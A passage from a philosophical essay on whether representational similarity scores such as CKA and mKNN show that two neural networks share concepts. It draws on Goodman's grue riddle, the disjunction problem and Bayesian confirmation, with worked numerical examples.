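Counting the properties that two things share does not avoid this, because Goodman showed that every pair shares the same number. If belonging to any class of things counts as a property, then in a universe containing only *a*, *b* and *c*, *a* and *b* share two properties, which are membership of {*a*, *b*} and of {*a*, *b*, *c*}. So do the other pairs. In a universe of *n* things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. No pair is more alike than another until someone decides which properties are important, and this depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group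 the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and the passengers by destination.

Goodman also applied the point to induction. Suppose a scientist plots several measurements and they fall on a straight line. The next point will resemble the earlier ones if it also falls on the line. But wherever it falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points, so it will resemble them in lying on that curve. The future will always be like the past in some way, and the difficulty is knowing which.

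The scores do quite well by this standard at first, because they specify exactly the respect in which two networks are similar. If mKNN with *k* = 10 is 1, each image in the sample has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks. Goodman also noted that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once we name the respect. Here too, we can drop the word and just make a statement about the neighbours of particular images.

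The score also does not show what the images that a network places close together have in common. Suppose the sample contains only red apples, green pears and yellow bananas. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape can give every photograph the same neighbours. They would differ on a green apple, which the first would place with the pears and the second with the apples.

Some psychologists think Goodman was too pessimistic about similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that a useful notion of similarity must specify the respects in which things are similar, but argue that the process of comparing things helps to supply those respects. Similarly, a network's weights determine which differences between images move their vectors apart. The weights therefore fix the respects, but one cannot recover them from the score.

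Goodman allowed that if many laboratory methods of comparing colours or sounds produce nearly the same map, closeness on that map can serve as a standard measure of similarity under the conditions of the experiments. CKA and mKNN do not meet even this requirement, because they can give very different results for the same two networks, as they did for the six photographs of apples, pears and buses.

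### What a matching state represents

The unsettled question about the infrared network was whether it misapplies the concept of an apple or correctly applies another concept. Jerry Fodor raised the same question about minds in 1987. On a simple theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it, so if dogs cause a brain state, that state represents dogs. But a horse in bad light may cause the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. The simple theory implies instead that the state represents "dog or horse in bad light", so the person has made no mistake. This is the *disjunction problem*. A disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or".

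Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren apply the disjunction problem to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that scores such as CKA measure how activations vary with inputs, and that this covariation cannot determine what a state represents, however well two networks match. They see a practical consequence of the problem in Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models have more opportunity to match by accident. The connection is loose, because researchers can correct for accidental matches by shuffling the captions, while the disjunction problem remains even when the match is genuine.

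"Dog or horse in bad light" resembles grue because each covers one kind of thing under familiar conditions and another under different ones. If researchers could run the infrared network on every possible image, Goodman's riddle would no longer arise, because it concerns unexamined cases. But they would still face Fodor's problem of deciding whether the network was making a mistake about pears.

An influential reply, which Ruth Millikan developed in 1984, is that what a state represents depends on its function. If creatures evolved a state because it helped them deal with dogs, it represents dogs, and they make a mistake when a horse triggers it in bad light. One objection comes from Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being created when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on this theory his states represent nothing,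 although he behaves just as the original person would. Networks have not evolved biologically either. Nicholas Shea's version of the theory (2018) allows a system to acquire functions by learning from feedback, so even Swampman's states would eventually represent things. Training can plausibly give a network's states functions in the same way. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what the later parts of a network do with a representation, which CKA and mKNN do not measure.

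This reply applies to unobserved cases in one sense. The infrared network learned from photographs in ordinary light, and its "apple" state was useful because it responded to apples. The state's response to infrared pears contributed nothing to the network's success in training. A follower of Millikan or Shea can therefore hold that the state represents apples, and that the network will be mistaken if it answers yes to an infrared pear. But this view does not help predict the answer, because the network will answer yes to the pear whatever its state represents.

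Even the judgement about correctness depends on a choice of predicate. Every photograph to which the network correctly answered yes showed an apple, but it also showed something that was "an apple in ordinary light or a pear in infrared". Millikan's follower rejects the longer description because its clause about infrared played no part in the network's past success. But in a vocabulary where the longer description is a single basic word, the definition of "apple" needs a clause about infrared, and that clause played no part in the past success either. One therefore needs a reason to treat "apple" as the projectible predicate before one can prefer it as the explanation of that success.

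## The argument that matching scores leave new cases open

Two networks can get a perfect similarity score and still treat new inputs in completely different ways. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A similarity score depends only on the representations of the sampled inputs.
2. For any encoder, there is another that gives every sampled input the same representation but gives some other inputs different ones.
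3. Both encoders therefore get the same score against any third network.
4. So no score, even a perfect one, excludes the second encoder.

Goodman's argument about emeralds has the same structure. The sample corresponds to the gemmologist's notebook, and the two encoders correspond to "green" and "grue". The conclusion is only about what a score rules out. A high score might still make agreement on new inputs more likely, and the four steps do not settle whether it does.

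### Two networks that differ above 3

Suppose the inputs are numbers. Network A represents each number *x* by *x* itself. Network B does the same for numbers up to 3, but represents every larger number by −*x*. Both networks assign the same value to each of the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, so comparing them on these inputs gives a score of 1 for both CKA and mKNN (with *k* = 2).

The researcher then adds the inputs 5 and 7.

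| Input | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in A | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Value in B | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −7 |
| Two nearest inputs in A | −1, 1 | −3, 1 | −1, 3 | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 3, 5 |
| Two nearest inputs in B | −1, 5 | −3, 1 | −1, 3 | −1, 1 | −3, 7 | −3, 5 |
| Neighbours in common | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The networks now share 8 of 12 neighbours, again using distances between the unscaled numbers, so mKNN falls to about 0.67. For CKA, we subtract each network's average, 2 in A and −2 in B. The squares of the results add up to 70 in each network, and the products of A's results with B's add up to −30. The correlation is −30/70, or about −0.43, and CKA is its square, about 0.18.

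Matching B's six values to the inputs at random would give an average CKA of 0.20, so by this score the networks agree no better than chance. Their mKNN score is still above its chance level of 0.40, partly because 5 and 7 remain next to each other in B.

The number 3 plays the same role here as the date *t* in the definition of grue. The first pair of scores was correct about the four inputs, but both scores would have stayed at 1 even with a million more inputs between −3 and 3, because the difference shows only on inputs above 3.

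### What a larger sample adds

The first step holds for CKA and mKNN, as their formulas show, but not for every way of comparing networks. Two networks with the same design and weights give the same output for every possible input, so comparing weights can in principle rule out differences even on inputs outside any sample. But separately trained networks have different weights even when they behave alike, which is one reason researchers compare representations instead.

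One might think the problem is just that samples are small. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a close relative of CKA that makes it easy to see why it is not. Their distance uses the same kind of similarity table as CKA, but measures how far apart two tables are. They define its true value relative to a distribution *P*, which specifies how often each input comes up:

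CKD² = the average of (*k*(*u*, *u*′) − *h*(*u*, *u*′))² over pairs of inputs *u* and *u*′ from *P*

Here *k* and *h* are the two networks' similarities after centering. An input that *P* never produces does not affect this average, however large the sample. If *P* produces only numbers between −3 and 3, the distance between A and B is exactly 0.

The paper's main result is that researchers can estimate this distance well from fairly few inputs. Doubling the numbers of sampled inputs and neurons at least halves the bound on the estimate's variance, whether the inputs vary in ten dimensions or ten thousand. Learning how a single neuron responds across all inputs takes far more inputs. At the standard rate Xiong and colleagues quote, if the neuron's response has a smoothness parameter of 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many inputs in ten dimensions and about 67 million times as many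 in fifty. A thousand photographs may therefore be enough to estimate average similarity accurately, while the networks' responses to many particular kinds of photograph remain unknown.

### Building the second encoder

The second step is trivial if an encoder can be any mathematical function, since one can keep the vectors for the sampled inputs and write down anything for the rest. A neural network cannot compute every function, so we also need to know whether the second encoder could be a network. B as defined above could not be a typical one, because its value jumps from 3 to −3 just above the input 3, and the output of most networks changes continuously. But the following formula has no jump:

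*x* − 5 × max(0, *x* − 3) + 3 × max(0, *x* − 5)

This formula gives 3 for the input 3, −5 for 5 and −7 for 7, and it equals B everywhere except between 3 and 5. Each "max" is the output of a ReLU, a very common kind of artificial neuron that stays at zero until its input passes some threshold. A network needs just two more ReLUs to compute this formula than to compute A.

The same method works for much larger networks. We can pick a weighted sum of the pixels that is higher for at least one possible image than for any image in the sample, and add a neuron that stays at zero until the sum passes its highest value in the sample. We then carry the neuron's signal through the later layers and add it to the representation. The new encoder matches the old one on the whole sample but differs from it on images above that threshold. If the signal is strong enough to change the readout's answer, the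 network's concept differs from the old one according to a rule, as a grue-like extension does.

The second step can fail if we know that the encoder belongs to a sufficiently restricted family. If every encoder had to multiply its input by a constant, A's value for the input 3 would fix its values for all other inputs, and nothing like B could exist. Similarly, two linear encoders that agree on a large and varied enough set of images agree on all images. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so 1,024 such pictures are too few to determine even a linear encoder, and real encoders are much more flexible. The score also does not contain the knowledge that an encoder belongs to a restricted family, so this knowledge has to come from the encoder's design or training and would be a bridging premise.

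### The same score against any third network

If two encoders assign the same vector to every sampled input, they produce the same similarity table and the same lists of neighbours, so any third network gets the same score against both. Correcting for chance does not change this. Searching for the best pair of layers does not change it either, because on the sampled inputs the extra neuron only adds a column of zeros to each layer it passes through, which leaves every dot product and distance the same.

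A stricter score would have the same limitation, because it would reveal more about the sampled inputs but nothing more about the others. Shi and colleagues describe a family of tests for whether two networks agree, ranked by strength, that all start from the networks' tables of dot products on shared inputs. Tests of shared neighbours, such as mKNN, are among the weakest, and the strongest test requires every distance between sampled inputs to be the same in both networks. Two encoders with identical tables pass and fail the same tests, including the strongest.

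The same limitation affects comparisons of outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, warns that two networks with very similar outputs on one set of inputs may not be similar in general. Those inputs may have been easy to classify, and unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

### What a random sample can rule out

So far, the argument has assumed nothing about how researchers choose the sample. If they draw it at random, they can calculate how much it is likely to have missed.

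Suppose two encoders differ only on inputs whose total probability is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 1,024 inputs, the number of captioned images Huh and colleagues used, misses them all with probability 0.99999¹⁰²⁴, or about 99 per cent. A researcher would need to sample about 300,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on which the encoders differ.

Even then, the researcher might not notice, because the score is an average. A sample of 15 million would contain about 150 of the inputs on which the encoders differ, but these would typically lower mKNN by only a few parts in 100,000. CKA could change more if those inputs had unusually large vectors. Checking inputs one at a time would be a better way to find the difference than using either score.

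For a yes/no concept, researchers can compare the networks' answers directly. Suppose two networks give the same answer to all 1,024 inputs in a random sample. If they disagreed on 0.3 per cent of inputs overall, only about 5 per cent of samples this size would show no disagreement. So with 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3 per cent.

This bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from. If no input is more than *M* times as likely in a new distribution as it was in the old one, a group of inputs that made up at most 0.29 per cent of the old distribution can make up at most *M* times that share of the new one.

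| *M* | Highest rate of disagreement compatible with the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 per cent |
| 10 | 2.9 per cent |
| 100 | 29 per cent |
| More than about 340 | 100 per cent |

Once *M* passes about 340, the sample places no limit on how often the networks disagree in the new setting, though they may still disagree rarely or never. A larger sample without disagreements would limit the rate for larger values of *M*. About 30,000 such inputs would limit the rate to below 1 per cent for an *M* of 100.

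*M* can easily become very large when inputs have many features. Suppose images have ten features that occur independently, and each becomes twice as common. An image with all ten is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as before. If the new setting contains inputs that the old one never produced, no finite *M* is large enough. A test set drawn only from photographs in ordinary light therefore gives no bound on how the infrared network described earlier answers infrared ones.

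These calculations also assume stronger evidence than CKA or mKNN can provide, because they start from two networks that gave the same answer all 1,024 times. Even a perfect score on either measure doesn't establish that, since neither is computed from the networks' answers.

### Differences in the readout

B differs from A in its encoder, but changing the readout can change a network's outputs in the same way. Suppose a plain readout outputs yes whenever the value it receives is above 0, and a capped readout outputs yes only when the value is above 0 and no higher than 3. We can also give B a corrected readout, which outputs yes when the value is above 0 or below −3.

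| Network | Answer to −3 and −1 | Answer to 1 and 3 | Answer to 5 and 7 | CKA with encoder A on all six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with the plain readout | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| A with the capped readout | no | yes | no | 1 |
| B with the plain readout | no | yes | no | 0.18 |
| B with the corrected readout | no | yes | yes | 0.18 |

Encoder A with the capped readout gives the same six answers as encoder B with the plain readout. Adding 5 and 7 to the sample reveals the change in B, but CKA and mKNN cannot reveal the capped readout on any inputs, because the network with that readout still uses A as its encoder. Conversely, B with the corrected readout gives the same six answers as A with the plain readout, although the CKA between the two encoders is no better than chance.

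Readouts also differ in trained networks. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, examined image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. Earlier work had suggested that such classifiers all end up much alike. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the more resistant classifiers had more similar representations just before the final layer on all four of the study's scores. But they agreed less often about what ordinary photographs showed.

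Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the representations were less similar for the photographs on which two classifiers disagreed. By three of the scores, the representations were more similar for those photographs. By the fourth, which compares the ten nearest neighbours, the typical difference was less than one neighbour. They then removed each classifier's final layer and trained a new one on the same representations. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, but they agreed with one another more than the originals had, except for some pairs that included one weak model. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the final layers.

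This result is limited evidence for grue-like concepts. The classifiers disagreed about familiar kinds of photograph, and the study did not look for a rule behind the disagreements. On two smaller image collections, greater resistance did not reliably make the representations more similar. Still, the ImageNet result shows that classifiers with similar representations can give different answers even on ordinary inputs.

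A with the plain readout and A with the capped readout have identical representations for every possible input, yet they disagree about 5 and 7. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) that similar representations support the same predictions on every task whose answer depends only on the input. The paper counts two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. But the predictions are certain to match only if both networks have perfect readouts, which extract all the relevant information. Almudévar and Ortega point out that the readouts networks actually have may give different answers.

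Their definition also differs from CKA. On the six inputs in the example, A and B each assign a different value to every input, so one could work out the input from either value. The two representations therefore count as fully similar under this definition, despite a CKA of 0.18. Adding −5 as a seventh input changes this, because B assigns −5 to both −5 and 5, while A assigns them different values. Similarity in this sense therefore depends on the distribution of inputs too.

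In some networks, even the answers to the sampled inputs can differ while the score is almost perfect. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how to construct such pairs from networks with one hidden layer. They measure similarity by the correlation between two networks' tables of dot products, which is closely related to CKA. The construction works as follows:

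1. Take two networks that compute different functions.
2. Copy the second network's hidden neurons into the first, but have the first network's readout ignore them. The first network still computes its original function.
3. Scale up the copied neurons until they dominate the first network's similarity table.

The correlation between the two tables then approaches 1, although the networks still compute different functions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations of deep linear networks. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each had found, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

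Theiss and colleagues show that when a sample has fewer images than each image has pixel values, a network can usually be changed so that it computes the same function but its table correlates as close to perfectly as one likes with any other table. But their guarantee for 1,024 images requires about 524,000 extra neurons. They also show that this freedom largely disappears if one always picks the network with the smallest weights among those that compute the same function. Under certain conditions, only one table is then possible, and each neuron's influence on it reflects what the neuron contributes to the output. The constructions therefore show that high scores can arise this way, but not that they do in trained networks.

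### Possible networks and likely ones

B is a contrived network, and so is one with half a million neurons that its readout ignores. Nobody who trained a network to copy numbers would expect to get B. Researchers have trained networks that respond normally to most inputs and differently when a particular condition holds, but this does not mean that ordinary training is likely to produce one. The four steps do not establish how likely this is, so someone who puts the chance at one in a billion can accept all four.

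That person still needs a reason for the low estimate. The score is not a reason to prefer A to B, because it would be the same for both. A common reason is that B is more complicated than A, since its description has to mention a threshold.

The physicist Markus Müller gives a precise version of this reply in *Law without law* (2019). He imagines an observer whose experience is a growing string of 0s and 1s. Let *f* be the test "the last digit is 1". Let *f*′ be a test that matches *f* on strings of up to *N* digits and gives the opposite result on longer strings. An observer who has seen only 1s, and fewer than *N* of them, has seen both tests succeed every time. After *N* digits, however, *f* can keep succeeding only if the next digit is 1, and *f*′ only if it is 0.

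Müller proves that, in his theory, a test that has always succeeded so far becomes almost certain to succeed again as the string grows. The theorem applies to both *f* and *f*′, but it describes only the long run, and Müller argues that *f* becomes reliable much sooner. His theory gives more probability to strings with shorter descriptions, and *f*′ takes longer to describe because its description has to include *N*, which he assumes is a large number with no short description. After *N* digits, the observer should therefore expect another 1. An observer should rely on *f*′ only after seeing the digits switch and the new pattern continue for a long time.

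This is a good answer within Müller's theory, because the theory postulates that simpler continuations are more probable. But the observer's string of 1s does not establish that postulate. The theory also makes a switch unlikely without ruling it out. After *n* digits of 1, the probability that the next digit is 0 is on the order of 1/*n* for most *n*.

Giving the same answer about neural networks requires showing that training favours simple encoders and that encoders like B are not simple in the relevant sense. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can give the same outputs on their training data and still differ internally. They suggest that a bias towards simple solutions makes large networks converge anyway. This is a further hypothesis about training, and it does not follow from the similarity scores.

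## Does the argument rule out all learning from experience?

One can raise the same argument against any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Suppose doctors give a new drug to a thousand patients, and everyone's blood pressure falls. The results fit the hypothesis that the drug lowers blood pressure, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that it lowers blood pressure in those thousand people and raises it in everybody else. Yet nobody would call the trial worthless. If the argument shows that similarity scores are no evidence about new inputs, it seems to show that drug trials are no evidence about new patients. According to this objection, an argument with that consequence must contain a mistake, and if drug trials count as evidence, similarity scores should too.

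The objection conflates two claims. The argument shows that a high score does not *exclude* a grue-like extension, just as no drug trial excludes the odd hypothesis about the drug. It does not follow that the evidence *gives no support*, which is a much stronger claim. On the usual view, evidence supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable, which it can do without ruling out every alternative.

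It also does not follow that similarity scores are as good as drug trials. Doctors know a good deal about patients besides the results of the trial. For example, kidneys work in much the same way whether or not a patient has enrolled, so a drug that helped only enrolled patients would be very surprising. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, points out that people have long known that a past pattern may continue in many ways. According to Norton, Goodman was new in arguing that no account of induction could choose between the continuations, because the definitions of "green" and "grue" are perfectly symmetrical. Norton thinks the argument fails because it relies on this perfect symmetry. Background knowledge like the doctors' can break the symmetry, so the question is whether researchers know anything comparable about neural networks.

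### What a high score does to the probabilities

Bayesians represent a person's degrees of belief as probabilities. To account for new evidence, they multiply the probability each hypothesis had beforehand (its *prior*) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true (its *likelihood*). They then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a researcher is about to compare two image networks on ordinary photographs. The networks "converge" if they represent these photographs in much the same way, and they "extend alike" if they also represent unfamiliar kinds of image in much the same way. The numbers below are invented.

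| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a high score | Probability after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The networks do not converge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| They converge and extend alike | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| They converge but diverge on unfamiliar images | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.05, 0.36 and 0.09. These add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column.

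The high score has made it much more probable that the networks extend alike, so it does support that hypothesis. But it has also made later divergence more probable. Extending alike was four times as probable as later divergence before the score, and it still is. The score could not change this ratio, because the two hypotheses differ only about images outside the sample and therefore give the score the same probability.

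After a second high score on ordinary photographs, the probabilities would be about 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Further high scores of this kind would bring the probability of extending alike closer to 0.8, but never above it. For someone who began with 0.25 for each of the last two hypotheses, that probability would never rise above 0.5.

In *No Model, No Inference* (1994), Elliott Sober finds the same pattern with emeralds. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds examined so far are green. Finding them green therefore raises the probability of both hypotheses, unless the result was certain beforehand. "All emeralds are green" ends up more probable than "all emeralds are grue" only if it started out more probable.

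Whether one hypothesis gained more support than the other depends on how we measure support. In the example with networks, the probability of extending alike rose by 0.32 and that of later divergence by 0.08, but both became 1.8 times as probable as before. Sober prefers to measure support by the difference, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 seems a bigger change than one from 0.0001 to 0.001. On his measure, the score supports extending alike more strongly, but only because that hypothesis had the higher prior.

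The original inference was also about whether the networks' concepts are grue-like, and two networks can extend alike because they share a grue-like concept. If the researcher had divided the prior of 0.4 into 0.36 for ordinary shared concepts and 0.04 for grue-like ones, the high score would have raised these to 0.648 and 0.072, leaving the ratio between them at nine to one.

### Support for new cases or the loss of a rival

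All the probability that extending alike gained came from the hypothesis that the networks do not converge. One might therefore doubt that the researcher has learned anything about unfamiliar images, since the score may only have eliminated a competing hypothesis.

Sober describes an urn in which this happens. It holds a thousand balls taken at random from a source that is half red and half green. The first 250 balls drawn from it are all green. The hypothesis that every ball in the urn is green is now vastly more probable than before, because any of those draws could have refuted it and none did. But the next ball is still as likely to be red as green, since its colour is independent of the others. The draws ruled out every hypothesis that put a red ball among the first 250, but they did not favour any of the remaining hypotheses over the others.

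Sober's example is slightly inexact because the person puts each ball back before drawing again. The same green ball may then be drawn twice, and after 250 green draws the probability that the next is green would be about 0.60. The result is exact if the drawn balls stay out of the urn.

Whether the networks are like the urn depends on how networks that do not converge would treat unfamiliar images. They might still treat infrared photographs alike, for example if both put all of them in one tight cluster far from everything else. Suppose "later divergence" means that the networks treat infrared photographs differently. The probability that they treat them alike then changes as follows:

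| Chance that networks which do not converge still treat infrared photographs alike | Overall probability before the high score | Overall probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

In the second row, for instance, the probability beforehand is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5. The third row is like the urn, because the score raises the probability that the networks extend alike without changing what the researcher should expect from infrared photographs. In the last row, the score makes agreement less likely.

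According to Sober, evidence raises the probability of a prediction only if the two have positive *covariance*, meaning they are true together more often than if they were unrelated. A shared physical structure could link the colours of different emeralds in this way. If structure determines colour and all emeralds have the same structure, we should expect them to be alike in colour even before examining one.

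Two networks also have a link of this kind, because each network processes both ordinary and infrared photographs with the same weights. This is a fair reason to think that networks that match on one are more likely to match on the other, so the first two rows are probably more realistic than the last two. But the link may be weak, because a neuron that stays at zero for every ordinary photograph can respond strongly to an infrared one. A high score can therefore be evidence that the networks will agree on new kinds of image, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the researcher already believes about the link.

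### Reasons for preferring "green"

One way to change the ratio of four to one is to get evidence more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose the researcher compares the networks on infrared photographs, and a high score has probability 0.9 if the networks extend their concepts alike to those images but 0.1 if they diverge on them. A high score would then raise the ratio to 36 to 1. But infrared photographs would now be observed inputs, and the same question would arise about other unfamiliar images.

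The other way is to have a reason for starting with a different ratio, which a bridging premise would supply. Sober argues that any such reason must include an assumption about the world that goes beyond past observations and pure reasoning.

Goodman preferred the predicates that people have projected most often, which he called the best *entrenched*. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, reads Goodman as trying to codify which inductive inferences are acceptable. The rule is a plausible description of what people accept, although Sober doubts that people find hypotheses less believable just because the words in them are unfamiliar. His main objection is that how people have used a word is not evidence about emeralds.

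The objection applies equally to networks. "Apple" is much better entrenched than "apple in ordinary light or pear in infrared", but this does not determine how a network will classify an infrared pear. Counting a concept as entrenched if many separately trained networks use it would not favor "apple" either. Both predicates apply to the same ordinary photographs, so networks that sort ordinary photographs of apples correctly have used both equally often.

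Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, relied instead on an innate human "flair" for natural kinds, which are groups whose members really are alike. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that people's standards of similarity change as they grow up, and that science eventually develops its own standards. Chemists, for instance, class diamond with graphite although the two look nothing alike. Quine's answer is better than an appeal to instinct alone, because people can revise standards that lead to bad predictions.

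However, both natural selection and science can only correct standards that have already failed. Before *t*, an animal that grouped things by grue would have survived as well as one that grouped them by green. Training has the same limitation. It adjusts a network's weights in response to errors on training examples, so it would not directly correct a peculiarity that affects only infrared photographs if the training set contains none.

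In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) tries to distinguish ordinary concepts from grue-like ones by what people can measure. A direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error, such as 20 degrees give or take 1. Scorzato requires this margin to be *convex*, meaning it includes everything between any two of its points, so a single thermometer reading cannot mean "about 20 or about 30".

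Suppose a gemmologist first examines a green emerald so close to *t* that the clock cannot show whether it was before or after. The result is a single small region when described by colour and time, but it splits in two when described by grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if examined just before *t* and bleen if examined just after. Scorzato concludes that nobody can measure grue directly with the precision available for green.

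Scorzato argues that a grue detector that secretly measured colour and time would still produce split margins, and that hiding the split would reduce accuracy. A device that detected grue directly would need new physical laws and a new measurable quantity in addition to the existing ones, so the grue theory would be more complex. Scorzato says convexity does not solve the riddle by itself, because good theories often mention things that nobody can measure, and an implausible theory can consist of a simple rule about measurable quantities with a long list of exceptions. He therefore selects theories by their accuracy and by the complexity of their assumptions when stated as briefly as possible in terms of directly measurable quantities.

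This is a real difference between green and grue, but it does not change the ratio. Scorzato deliberately does not claim that less complex theories are more likely to be true, since he regards the demand for such a guarantee as a return to David Hume's problem of justifying any prediction at all. To get a probability from his proposal, we would also have to assume that the world, or the training of networks, tends to produce the less complex result. Sober holds that whenever a simpler hypothesis is more probable, it is because of some fact about the subject, not because of simplicity itself.

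The proposal is also hard to apply to image networks, whose direct measurements are pixel values. Neither "apple" nor "apple in ordinary light or pear in infrared" is a pixel value, so we would have to compare their full definitions in terms of pixels, and nobody has written either definition.

### How people came to observe these cases

Other answers concern how the observed cases came to be observed. Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that we should not project a property if we know the observed cases would have lacked it if nobody had observed them. In the standard illustration, from *Counterfactuals and Grue*, an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. The same kind of condition rules out more ordinary mistakes. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because those lobsters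 would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

Jackson's condition concerns what we know, while later versions by Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm require only belief. A person who sincerely believed that unobserved emeralds were blue could satisfy the weaker condition and project "grue". The stronger condition is harder to use, because to know that an emerald would have been green if nobody had observed it, we seem to need some knowledge of unobserved emeralds already. Scorzato notes that Goodman regarded the problem of what would have happened in other circumstances as essentially equivalent to the riddle.

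Goodman also invented the word "emerose" for anything that is either an emerald someone has examined or a rose nobody has examined. Every examined emerose is green, and each would have been green even if nobody had examined it, so Jackson's condition permits the conclusion that all emeroses are green. Unexamined roses make that conclusion false. Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore added in 1980 that the examined things must be ones that would still have belonged to the same group if nobody had examined them. An unexamined emerald is not an emerose, so the revised condition blocks the inference.

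Other philosophers treat the riddle as a problem about samples. Moreland, in *On Projecting Grue*, argued that nobody can rule out predicates such as "grue" in advance, and that whether they are projectible depends on the ways a given sample is random. Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a related view in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003). In *Online Papers*, he summarises it as the view that much of the grue problem belongs with the familiar problems of *confounding* and *bias* in data analysis. Bias arises when a survey about exercise recruits people at a gym. Confounding arises when some other factor produces the pattern, as cooking does when every lobster in a sample is red. On this reading, being examined before *t* is a confounder, because whether a green stone counts as grue depends on it.

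The same observations can therefore be good or bad evidence depending on the procedure people followed, according to Mind and Reality's *Lecture 16*. The main difficulty is deciding which factors matter. The crows that people have seen are black because they are rich in melanin, a pigment that albino crows lack. If every such factor counted as a confounder, nobody could ever have had good reason to think that crows are black.

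Neth's *Random Emeralds* shows how much we can infer from a premise about sampling when it holds. Neth assumes that people draw emeralds at random and that green is *observation-independent*, meaning that knowing which emeralds are green gives no information about the order in which people will observe them. Every order of a given mixture of green and blue stones is then equally likely.

Suppose there are ten emeralds, and "all grue" means that the first five are green and the last five blue. Five green and five blue stones can come in 252 orders, and only one of these fits "all grue", so the prior probability of "all grue" cannot exceed 1 in 252. With fifty emeralds, where the first five are green and the rest blue, the limit is 1 in 2,118,760. "All green" has no such limit, because fifty green stones can come in only one order.

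A grue speaker might try to turn this argument around by assuming that grue is observation-independent. Neth replies with an example showing that random sampling alone does not make grue observation-independent, whichever words we start with. In it, two emeralds, *a* and *b*, come in random order. The chance that both are blue is 0.6, and the chance that both are green is 0.4. If we learn that *a* is green, it is still equally likely to come first or second. But *a* is grue if it is either green and first (prior probability 0.2) or blue and second (prior probability 0.3), so if we learn that *a* is grue, it is more likely to come second.

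The grue speaker can still insist on different starting probabilities. Neth accepts that the laws of probability allow this, but argues that such a person must believe that a stone's colour helps predict when people will draw it, even if they draw at random. He says little about what justifies our belief that colour does not help predict this. His answer is therefore a bridging premise, since it is plausible and the conclusion depends heavily on it, but the green emeralds do not establish it.

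### In-distribution inputs as a sample

A similar calculation applies to a random sample of photographs. Suppose researchers choose 25 photographs at random from a collection of 50 to test whether two networks give them the same labels. Because the networks' weights are already fixed, the choice has no effect on the labels. The hypothesis that the networks agree on exactly the 25 chosen photographs and disagree on the other 25 therefore has a prior probability of at most about 1 in 126 trillion. The researchers can thus learn from experience about the rest of the collection.

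The infrared case is different because researchers mostly test networks on images like those in the training data, not on a random sample of every image a network might receive. If the fifty images were 25 ordinary photographs and 25 infrared ones, and researchers tested only the ordinary ones, the limit of 1 in 126 trillion would not apply. Neth makes the same point about emeralds. If green stones are lighter than blue ones and lie nearer the surface, miners will tend to find the green ones first, and a run of green followed by blue would be no great coincidence.

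Whether an image resembles the training data can also affect how a network represents it. Two networks trained on similar data receive similar corrections for ordinary photographs, which may partly explain why they agree about them. If the training data contain no infrared photographs, the way the networks represent infrared photographs is a by-product of the corrections for ordinary ones. Resemblance to the training data may therefore be a confounder, as cooking was for the lobsters.

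Jackson's question therefore has two answers. If researchers had left a particular photograph of an apple out of their sample, the networks would have represented it in the same way, because calculating a score does not change the weights. But if the photograph had been infrared, and so unlike the training data, the networks might have represented it differently. Testing on photographs not used in training does not remove this second problem if they come from the same collection as the training data. Such a test can show that the networks have not merely memorised particular pictures, but every picture in it still resembles the training pictures.

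The word "image" can hide the difference in the way "emerose" does. If researchers have tested only photographs, true observations support the statement that two networks "agree on images", but the statement also covers X-rays, diagrams and infrared pictures. Researchers have one advantage over Goodman's gemmologist because they can photograph the same apple in ordinary and infrared light and run both pictures through the networks, whereas nobody can make an examined emerald unexamined.

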